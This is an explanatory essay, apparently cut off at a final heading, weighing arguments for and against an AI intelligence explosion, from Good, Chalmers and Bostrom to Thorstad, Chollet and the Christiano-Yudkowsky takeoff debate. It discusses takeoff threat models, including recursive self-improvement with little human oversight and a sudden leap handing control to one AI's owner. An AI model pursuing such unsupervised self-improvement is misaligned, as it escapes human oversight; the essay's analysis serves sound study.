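# Would human-level AI lead to a rapid intelligence explosion? The arguments for and against

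## What an intelligence explosion is and how the idea arose

An intelligence explosion is a large and rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), driven by research that AI systems carry out themselves. Once AI systems built by people are good enough at AI research, they help to build better systems, which then help even more. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists have argued since the 1960s about where this loop would lead. Some expect it to take AI from the level of a capable person to far beyond any human within a few years or even months, while others expect it to weaken.

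Human-level AI is AI that can do the intellectual work of a capable person, including AI research, at no greater cost. Cost matters because a machine that matched a researcher but cost a hundred times as much to run would speed up research very little. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those tasks, so a superb chess program or theorem prover does not qualify. Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence.

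Recursive self-improvement means that AI contributes to the making of better AI, which contributes more in turn. The term alone says nothing about whether progress speeds up, because each improvement may also make the next one harder to find. Suppose that a company keeps its staff and its chips constant, lets its AI take part in the research, and measures the capability of its best model once a year, in a unit that starts at 1. Progress could then go in any of these ways:

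| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Steady | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Accelerating | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 |

When progress fades in this way, the AI's growing help only just offsets the growing difficulty of the research. Capability grows by the same amount each year, so its growth rate falls from 100% to 25%. Steady progress is already exponential, because the AI's help outgrows the difficulty by enough to double capability every year. In the accelerating case, the yearly multiple itself rises, from two to three, four and five. The feedback loop operates in every row, and the rows look the same after one year.

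*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Tom Cunningham, Lukas Althoff and colleagues (2026), reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for singular growth, meaning growth whose equation reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, if the first doubling took a year and every later doubling took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Real growth can't reach infinity, so the equation would have to stop holding before then. Most other writers use the term more loosely, for any very large and very fast rise.

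Cunningham and colleagues also supply a more useful term, self-sustaining acceleration, which means AI progress that keeps speeding up even with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. The accelerating row qualifies because the imaginary company hired nobody and bought nothing. Real companies hire staff and buy chips. They cite estimates that the total quantity of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. When inputs are growing like this, fast or even accelerating progress may be due in large part to the spending on them.

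### How a model is made and improved

The systems in question are mostly large language models, which are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network to predict what comes next in a text, adjusting the weights slightly after each error. In a later stage, they commonly have the model attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing programs that must pass a test, and adjust the weights to make successful approaches more likely. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the company runs the model to answer questions or do work, which is called inference.

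All of this uses compute, meaning the amount of computation available or the chips that supply it. Training compute goes into producing a final model, inference compute into running finished models, and experimental compute into testing research ideas, usually by training many smaller or partial models to see whether a change helps. Testing takes a surprisingly large share. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs.

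A company can improve a model by using more compute, more or better data, or better algorithms, which are the methods for designing and training the network. Researchers track progress in algorithms through algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when reaching a given capability takes half as much training compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple measure of this progress, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is nine or ten doublings of efficiency, or roughly one every nine months.

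Researchers achieve such gains by proposing changes to the training method, writing code, running experiments and using the results to decide what to try next. A finished model can take over parts of that work. If its contributions make the next training run more effective, the next model is more capable and can take over more. The generation time is the time from one improved AI to the next AI it helps to build, including the thinking, the experiments and the training run.

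So the model does not usually rewrite its own weights. Producing its successor takes a company with many people and chips. The critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) therefore has some reason to ask the field, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, what exactly the "self" in self-improvement is. In August 2026 the news site Axios reported, in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, that humans still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

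### From Good's paper to the economists' models

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the phrase. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) traces it to lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1949 on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann held that machines below a critical level of complexity can only produce simpler ones, but that above this level the process can become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself. Two years later, Alan Turing expected that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" once they had begun to think.

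The most widely quoted statement of the idea comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing. He sketched it in 1959 and gave it its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He argued that a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would exist before 2000.

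Twenty years later, Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of inductive inference, described the loop with equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In his model, the computer science community grows as machines join it. Solomonoff also noted how little the programs of his day could do to improve themselves. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko had succeeded in several problem areas, but Lenat could not get it to devise good rules of thumb for its own use.

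The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a far wider public in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence "the Singularity", a term he credited to von Neumann, and described it as a point past which existing models of the world stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Minds above the human level would create still better ones "on a still-shorter time scale". The essay also contains an early version of the opposite forecast, which people quote much less. Vinge wrote that perhaps nobody would manage to automate the increasingly complex design work behind better hardware, in which case computing power would level off and an intelligence explosion would never begin.

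Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, brought the term "recursive self-improvement" into use and may have coined it in 2001. Cunningham's collection *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes his account of a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. By 2013 Yudkowsky had recast the matter as a question of returns, meaning how much additional thinking power an AI gains when it invests its thinking power in improving itself. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then made the scenario a standard topic of academic and public debate. In this scenario, an early AI designs an improved version of itself, the improved version does the same, and the process may continue until it produces superintelligence.

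Terms such as "slow takeoff" mean little in debates about speed unless they specify a length of time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018 that a takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The economist Robin Hanson had put the world economy's doubling time at about 15 years in 2008. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore involve growth nearly four times as fast as that, which few people outside the debate would call slow.

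Economists had meanwhile begun to ask under what conditions the loop would accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues trace their field to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which derived conditions under which automation could make growth explosive, and to Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff, which centred on compute. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek concluded in 2023 that automating research would hasten a rise in economic growth but might not produce one on its own. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Davidson narrowed the question to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI becomes dramatically more capable through better software alone. More models followed in 2026, including one by Davidson, Korinek and two co-authors in which discoveries in one field of research speed up others and economic growth funds further research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*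 (Ord, 2026) drew on several of these earlier papers.

What Good had taken as certain thus became a condition that could hold or fail, depending on quantities that would have to be measured. The subject also gained mainstream attention. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and colleagues (2026), lists among its authors Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Bradley Olson (2026) covered the scientists' warning for Axios that September under the headline *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

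### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Many current disputes shrink or disappear once the parties define "intelligence explosion". In a July 2026 note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill of METR, an organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems, sorted the ways people use the term. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, as in the accelerating row of the table. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic require full autonomy, meaning an AI system that designs and develops its own successor.

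Recursive self-improvement has been going on for a long time under the loosest of these definitions. Cunningham and colleagues remark that a technology's contribution to its own improvement could describe almost any technology in human history. It had not happened under the definition that requires full autonomy by June 2026, when Favaro and Clark wrote "We are not there yet". People who agree on the facts may disagree about whether it has begun because they use different definitions.

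Autonomy and acceleration can also occur separately. An AI could do all the research without human help and still produce the fading series, if improvements became hard enough to find. A mixed team of people and machines could produce the accelerating series while humans still made some of the decisions. As Cunningham records, Clark separated the two ideas in his newsletter that same June, describing a "maximalist" version in which an AI designs its successor and a "prosaic" version in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up and the gains compound.

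Engineers also use terms for self-improvement loosely. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Mingguang Chen, Licheng Wang and Bo Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" covered very different ambitions, from a system that revises its own outputs, which improves the answer without changing the model, to one that conducts AI research.

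The confusion has practical effects. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Some prominent people in AI safety said the findings made them feel physically ill, while sceptics replied that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Iron Makes Iron*, objected that the people who were alarmed were treating all use of AI in AI research as one danger. The employee distinguished "weak" from "strong" recursion and argued that the risk lies in letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight. On that view, a company could speed up its research a great deal without running this risk. That would not reassure people who worry about the speed itself, so clearer definitions would settle only part of the dispute.

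Cunningham and Whitfill decided to stop using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. They ask how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. That question is narrower than the one usually debated in public. In his introduction to Ramez Naam's essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the economist Noah Smith describes a widespread belief in the AI world that as AI gets better at improving itself, a "fast takeoff" will follow. This belief combines claims about whether progress would accelerate, how fast it would go and how far.

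Whether progress would accelerate with staff and chips held constant depends on how fast the AI's help grows compared with the difficulty of the research. It also depends on whether progress is limited by something the AI cannot supply, such as chips for experiments. In their METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill identify the least certain step as how much a more capable model raises the rate at which algorithms improve.

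Speed also depends on how long each generation takes. If each step of the accelerating series took a month, capability would reach 120 times its starting value in four months. If each step took a decade, the same increase would take forty years, and few people would call it an explosion. Even at a constant growth rate, growth could be explosive in the ordinary sense. Capability that doubled every month would rise about 4,000-fold in a year.

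An acceleration can also be real but short. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chips. If these already run at half of their maximum possible efficiency, no amount of intelligence can improve them by more than a factor of two. AI may quickly find gains in one part of the work, then run out of them while other parts lag. The economists call the result a growth spurt, which could end a little above human level or last long enough to reach superintelligence.

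## Good's argument and the objections to its premises

Good's argument takes up only a few sentences of his 1965 paper. "Ultraintelligent" is his word for the machine he has in mind, and in numbered steps the argument goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines".
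4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 almost follows from steps 1 and 2. Those steps imply that the machine is a better designer than any person, but not that it can design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, added the missing premise that people designed the machine. If the machine's best design is better than the best human design, it is also better than the machine, which is itself a human design. This assumes that a better designer produces better designs, and not just the same designs sooner.

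Step 4 requires much more, namely that the machine builds what it could design, that its successor can do the same, and that the gains don't shrink too fast. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers and each later gain is half the previous one, so 5%, then 2.5%. Each machine designs a better one without end, as Good expected, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the designers' level. Good gave no reason to rule this out. The abstract of his paper stops at step 3 and doesn't mention an explosion.

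In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers repeats a parody he heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. Suppose a "superteacher" surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this. A teacher who is 10% better probably doesn't turn out pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the human brain limits what any training can achieve. A defender of Good can fairly reply that AI designers don't have to work with a fixed brain, but this reply relies on facts about AI that Good's four steps don't establish.

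### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where it fails. He claims that people will create human-level AI, that AI beyond the most intelligent human will follow soon after, and that superintelligence will follow soon after that. By "soon" he means within decades, and by "superintelligence" he means AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The claims hold only if there are no "defeaters", his term for things that keep intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A war, an energy shortage, a legal ban or a lack of interest could do this. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of motivation or active prevention.

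His case for the middle claim depends on how people reach human-level AI, because some methods don't lead beyond it. Parents create human-level intelligence all the time but have no easy way to create greater intelligence, and making a brain simulation more exact only makes it a closer copy of the brain. With a learning algorithm, however, designers can go further by improving it or training it for longer. Since today's leading systems come from machine learning, this claim is the least doubtful part of the argument.

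The step to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Write G(x) for the intelligence of a system x, and D(x) for the intelligence of the best system that x can design. The thesis is that whenever a is more intelligent than b,

D(a) / D(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

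If people are at level 1 and the best system they can design is at level 1.1, then by the thesis that system's best design is at least 1.1 times as intelligent as theirs, which puts it at level 1.21 or higher. After n generations the level is at least 1.1ⁿ, so it passes 100 by the 49th generation. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one kind of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

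Even so, the thesis does not imply an explosion. A gain of 10% in every generation is steady growth, like the middle row of the table in the previous section, and its speed depends entirely on the generation time. The hundredfold rise takes about half a century if each generation takes a year, and less than a year if each takes a week. Chalmers expected short generations because the machines would run on much faster hardware than brains, and he suspected that the gains would grow from one generation to the next, but the thesis does not support either claim.

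### Bostrom's formula for the speed of improvement

Chalmers's chain counts generations. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom instead described how fast intelligence improves at any given moment, with a formula that the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, examines at length:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort one more unit of intelligence takes. The formula makes it easy to see why an AI's growing help settles nothing by itself. Suppose that the AI does the designing, so that effort rises in step with its intelligence, I. The outcome then depends on what happens to the difficulty:

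| Recalcitrance as I rises | Rate of change | Course of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (1/I) | I² | Growth speeds up and reaches infinity at a finite date |
| Stays constant | I | Exponential growth with a constant doubling time |
| Rises in proportion (I) | Constant | Equal gains every year |
| Rises with the square (I²) | 1/I | Smaller gains every year |

In every row, doubling an AI's intelligence doubles the effort it contributes, so the rows differ only in how hard further progress becomes.

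Bostrom's argument for an explosion uses the top row. In his example, intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and would become infinite at 18 months. He used history to support his assumption that recalcitrance falls. If computer systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months while the effort behind them stayed roughly constant, each further unit of capacity must have been getting easier to add.

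Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant. He cites an estimate that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept up the pace only by spending vastly more. He adds that a chip's capacity is not the same as the intelligence of the program running on it. With those corrections, the same history points to rising recalcitrance, which belongs in the lower half of the table.

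Bostrom had other reasons to expect easy progress. Engineers might quickly simplify the first working simulation of a brain. An AI might absorb the whole Library of Congress or run on more hardware, or a single clever insight might be all that was missing. Thorstad grants that some of these could bring rapid gains at first, but he sees no reason to think the gains would continue round after round, and Bostrom's examples don't provide one. Bostrom also offers no evidence that such an insight is likely, though it is possible.

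The formula is true by definition, because recalcitrance is defined as effort divided by progress. It is useful because it separates the AI's contribution from the difficulty of the work, which people often confuse. It can't predict anything until someone chooses a unit of intelligence and measures how much useful effort a better AI supplies and how quickly the work gets harder. Bostrom assumed these quantities rather than measuring them.

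### Is intelligence one quantity that can rise?

All these versions treat intelligence as a number, and Chalmers points out that whether the argument works depends heavily on the scale. Suppose successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on one scale. On a logarithmic scale, which counts the doublings, the same machines score 0, 1, 2 and 3, so their scores rise by a constant amount instead of a constant multiple. For any scale on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. "Ten per cent more intelligent" therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a scale and justifies the choice.

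Chalmers responded by restating the argument without relying on the concept of intelligence. This version assumes that some ability amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with more still, and that the abilities people care about rise along with it. His main candidate for the self-amplifying ability is programming. The second assumption gives the argument a new way to fail, because programming ability might explode without improving wisdom or diplomacy. Chalmers answers that a system that is superb at programming might be able to build one that is good at diplomacy, even if it lacks that skill itself. He regards the strength of such links as an open question, which seems right.

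François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, raised a more radical objection in a 2017 essay on the impossibility of an intelligence explosion. In his own summary, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he denied that general intelligence exists, arguing that a brain is one piece of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and said that children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, never develop human intelligence. He also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when results are averaged over all possible problems.

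Yudkowsky replied passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he had founded. He pointed out that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including worlds of pure noise where the past is no guide to the future. Our world has patterns, so some methods are more general than others in it.

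His illustration is a coin that may be biased. One method always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, which is about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. Laplace's rule soon does almost as well as the fixed method when the true probability is 73%, and much better when it is 7%. But if the coin keeps landing heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on one third for heads, while a person notices the pattern and predicts nearly every flip. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no real computer can carry out, would find any pattern that a short program could generate. People come somewhere in the middle of this ordering, and the theorem doesn't show that they are near the top.

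Yudkowsky makes the stronger case in this exchange. People already learn to fly aeroplanes, which evolution never prepared them to do, and he expects they could learn to steer an octopus-like robot through a set of controls. On the feral children, he answers that human children have practically always grown up among other people, so natural selection did not favour a brain that could develop without them. Someone might still be able to build such a brain, even though it never evolved.

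Good's argument thus requires that the ability to do AI research can rise well past the human level, not that intelligence is a single quantity. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the upper limit, and I know of no argument from Chollet that shows otherwise.

### Does more intelligence bring proportionately better design?

Chalmers offered one piece of evidence for the proportionality thesis. He wrote that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems fairly small, yet Turing's work led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case from the start of computing is weak evidence about later rounds, because easy discoveries are most plentiful at the start. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed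 a computer, so the example doesn't link design ability to intelligence. Turing's achievements are also a good reason to think the gap in design ability was large.

These objections are sound and leave the thesis without historical support. Chalmers had said in his reply to commentators on his paper that the success of his argument might depend largely on proportionality, and he was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on it.

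Thorstad also cites contrary evidence from a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

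But the same results can look modest or explosive, again depending on the scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and every 400 points of difference multiply the stronger player's odds by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. The survey also compares computing power with performance, whereas Chalmers's proportionality thesis compares the ability of a designer with the ability of what it designs. Thorstad's figures seriously weaken Bostrom's argument from hardware, but they don't test Chalmers's thesis directly.

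It is easy to believe that better AI researchers produce better AI, but how much better has to be measured. Cunningham and Whitfill identified much the same step as the least certain in the loop.

### Does the process repeat?

Many early attempts at self-improving programs worked for a while and then stalled. In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist John Storrs Hall (2007) says this record led many researchers to speak of a "bootstrap fallacy", the mistake of believing that a machine could improve itself without limit. They also had a theoretical reason for pessimism. A system that learns quickly has to start with strong assumptions about what it will find, and those assumptions keep it from learning whatever doesn't fit them.

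Hall countered this with the example of science. An individual scientist may cling to a wrong assumption for life, but others start from different assumptions, and some of them avoid the mistake, as Alfred Wegener did with continental drift. Hall saw no upper bound on what the scientific community could learn in the long run. He argued that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines that works as science does.

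He cautiously concluded that takeoff would be slower than Vinge and others had feared, because unlimited feedback would need a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists. Some of his supporting reasons are out of date. He expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, because automatic programming was then one of the weakest parts of the field. Programming has since become one of the things AI systems do best, but his central point doesn't depend on that forecast.

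Chollet, too, located human intelligence mostly in civilisation rather than in the individual brain, and held that civilisations, unlike brains, improve themselves. According to Mind Matters (2018), he expected this improvement to continue at a linear pace. Hall and Chollet agree that the group matters more than the individual, but they expect very different things from a group of machines.

Yudkowsky considered the distinction unimportant, since a hundred AIs working together could have the same effect as one. He cited the Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence that a machine can do without an inherited culture. Human players built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and the earlier AlphaGo began by learning from records of their games. AlphaGo Zero reached a vastly superhuman level without any human games, after three days of playing against itself.

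Go is an unusually favourable case, however. A computer can play millions of games at little cost, and the winner of each is certain. In AI research, testing an idea can take a long and expensive training run. AlphaGo Zero also improved its play but not its learning method, which people designed. The loop can therefore still run despite Chollet's objection, but the laboratories, the chip supply and the experiments have to speed up along with the AI's thinking.

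Thorstad argues that one slow step can limit the speed of a whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can shrink to almost nothing but the last tenth can't shrink at all, the program becomes at most ten times faster. Mines, factories and power plants could limit AI progress in the same way. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Thorstad argues that cleverer researchers would face this difficulty too, because it comes from the problems themselves. He also warns about extrapolating growth, using the example of a well-known 1960 model that projected an infinite human population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion.

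He argues against the claim that growth would keep accelerating until machines were several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he is right that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides it. But he also allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Even in his population example, the number of people rose nearly sevenfold from 1.6 billion in 1900. A sevenfold increase in the ability to do AI research could matter a great deal, though it would fall far short of the explosion he rejects.

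The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel gave the most confident answer to such worries in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). Their one condition for an explosion was an AI that could understand its own design and do useful work in an AI laboratory. They then examined a list of possible limits compiled by the futurist Anders Sandberg: economic growth, investment, slow experiments, complex software, scarce hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light.

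They argued that a working human-level AI would attract all the investment it could use, and the sums that companies have since spent on much less capable systems support this. They conceded that an AI that needed a supercomputer would be hard to copy, which would slow the early stages.

They argued that more intelligence should lead to faster ways of running experiments. Research laboratories complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, but rarely that experiments take too long, and it would be odd if research had reached the limits of both at the same moment. This is a good reason to think that the first additional researchers would help, but a much weaker one to think that the thousandth copy of an AI researcher would, because adding researchers would make experiments the scarcer of the two. A laboratory can also be short of both at once if it divides its budget so that another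 dollar buys as much progress whether it is spent on researchers or on experiments.

Loosemore and Goertzel argued that an AI that couldn't improve its own software could develop faster hardware instead, and that a thousandfold increase in speed would count as an explosion. They relied on speed again when they discussed bandwidth and the speed of light. The hardware argument replaces Good's claim about ever better designs with a claim about faster ones. It also makes the explosion depend on chip manufacturing, one of the slow industrial processes that Thorstad expects to delay it.

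None of the objections shows that the process can't repeat. The remaining questions are how many times it would repeat before the gains became negligible and how long each round would take. Loosemore and Goertzel had in mind a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level. They were willing to call it an explosion of sorts even if it took a century, which would require a doubling only about every ten years. Thorstad wouldn't call that an explosion. Loosemore and Goertzel also imagined a first human-level AI that might take five years to double its intelligence if it ran on rare and costly hardware, or two months if it ran on ordinary machines. If those rates held, it would reach a thousand times the human level in about fifty years in the first case and twenty months in the second.

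## Whether reaching human level is a threshold

Loosemore and Goertzel measure the explosion from the point when AI reaches human level, as most writers on the subject do. It isn't obvious why that point should be special. Human level is just where evolution had got to with one species, and a machine's design doesn't change when its results match a person's. Those who expect a sharp change argue that research would no longer have to wait for people. They also point to chimpanzees, whose brains are built much like ours but who have never made even a wheel.

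The disagreement matters because, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, a sudden leap would come with little warning and give complete control to whoever had the first such AI, while the usual political and economic competition would shape a gradual change.

### When no step waits for a person

Suppose that a research project takes people 100 days, one task after another. As in Thorstad's example of the computer program, the part that stays slow limits the whole: if AI does 90% of the work in no time at all, 10 days remain. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* applies the same arithmetic to staff: automating half the tasks in AI research is loosely like doubling the number of researchers, and automating 90% is like having ten times as many. Real AI needs some time for its share, so the gain also depends on how much faster than people it works:

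| Share of the work that AI does | Project speed if AI is 10 times as fast as people | Project speed if AI is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

In the right-hand column, going from 99% to full automation raises the project's speed from 91 times the original to 1,000 times, because the one remaining day of human work had taken up nearly all the time. In the middle column, the same step adds only 9% to the speed. Full automation is therefore a sharp threshold only if AI is already far faster than people at everything else.

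Christiano addressed this in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which also proposed the four-year test for a slow takeoff. He argued that just before people leave a process entirely, they will be improving its output modestly rather than delaying it. His reason was that a company that is free to choose will stop waiting for its staff once AI does a task nearly as well and much faster. In a written exchange about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky thought this poorly described how cars replaced horses or how people dropped out of top-level Go.

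As an exception, Christiano thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities, and then one day changed their minds. A government could cause such a takeoff by requiring a person to approve every experiment and later dropping the rule.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that AI won't reach the human level on every research task at once. That spreads automation over a longer period, but it can also make the last step bigger, because by the time AI can do the hardest part of the work, it may be far faster than people at the rest.

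### The comparison with a chain reaction

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrated a different kind of threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction grows exponentially if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies away if it leads to fewer than one. In Fermi's reactor the average reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second if none of the neutrons had been delayed.

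For AI, the corresponding number is how much further improvement each improvement produces. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall without outside help or to improve explosively, with only a narrow range in between. Christiano answered that AIs that are mediocre at improving themselves will come before AIs that are great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a reactor with a multiplication factor of 0.999 behaves very differently from one at 1.001.

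The difference between a factor just below 1 and one just above it takes a long time to appear. At 0.999, an initial improvement leads to others that total about a thousand times its size before the process fades. At 1.001 the process never fades, but the improvement per round takes almost 700 rounds to double. In a reactor, where each round lasts a tiny fraction of a second, 700 rounds pass quickly. If each round of AI research took a month, the doubling would take 58 years.

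A sharp change therefore requires the number to rise well above one soon after passing it. Yudkowsky thinks it would, because a more intelligent AI is also better at finding improvements. That claim is in dispute, and the reactor analogy can't settle it; he said he didn't intend to argue by analogy. There is also no reason the threshold must fall at human level. People and AI working together could pass it while the AI was still well below that level, and Yudkowsky considers Good's starting point, a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, far higher than necessary.

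### Chimpanzees and humans

The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two lineages split only a few million years ago. Yudkowsky doubts that size explains much of the difference in achievement. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a bigger brain had been enough, our ancestors would probably have become human much sooner. He attributes most of the difference to better algorithms in the brain.

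He drew two conclusions from this history. First, he saw no sign that gains in intelligence were becoming drastically harder to find, because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If evolution could keep making gains without foresight, he argued, researchers who improved their own minds should make gains faster and faster.

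The other conclusion is that what a mind can accomplish might jump suddenly. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech" but well under 10% of humans' impact on the world. Likewise, an AI just short of human level might have little effect until a slight improvement gave it an enormous one.

Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to produce technology, and that an individual gains little from passing knowledge to the next generation. An ability that isn't selected for can improve abruptly when a small change happens to affect it. AI developers, by contrast, continually select for usefulness, so they should pick up useful abilities early and improve them steadily.

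Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also attributes the human leap to causes specific to evolution. Most of what an animal learned in its lifetime died with it, until human culture allowed each generation to build on the last. AI developers already train their systems on that accumulated culture, so they can't produce a comparable leap by starting to preserve learning that was previously lost.

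Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change in design brought a huge range of abilities at once. He concluded that such changes exist and that AI developers could come across one too.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo examined the disagreement by asking why no other animal has developed a culture like ours. One possible explanation, implied by Christiano's argument, is that culture would have been an easy gain but evolution wasn't selecting for it. Another is that culture is of little use until a species is already close to humans in other ways. If animals copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through about ten copies before one of them gets it wrong, and at 95% it passes through about twenty. Steady improvement in copying would then cause a sudden rise in the value of culture, which deliberate selection would not smooth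 out. Ngo gave the first explanation a 45% chance of being the most important and the second 40%.

Ngo also doubted that AI researchers would spot every simple improvement early, since the field dismissed neural networks for a long time after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. An idea found late, when researchers have far more compute, could cause a bigger jump than it would have earlier. Even so, he moved only slightly towards expecting a very rapid takeoff.

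The human case shows that a modest change in brains can lead to a vast change in achievement, and Christiano's reply doesn't rule that out. But it happened only once, under conditions that differ from AI development in several important ways, and both sides can explain it. It is also a poor guide to speed, because the biological change took millions of years, while most of the technology came in the last ten thousand years, with hardly any further change in the brain.

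### A slightly worse AI comes first

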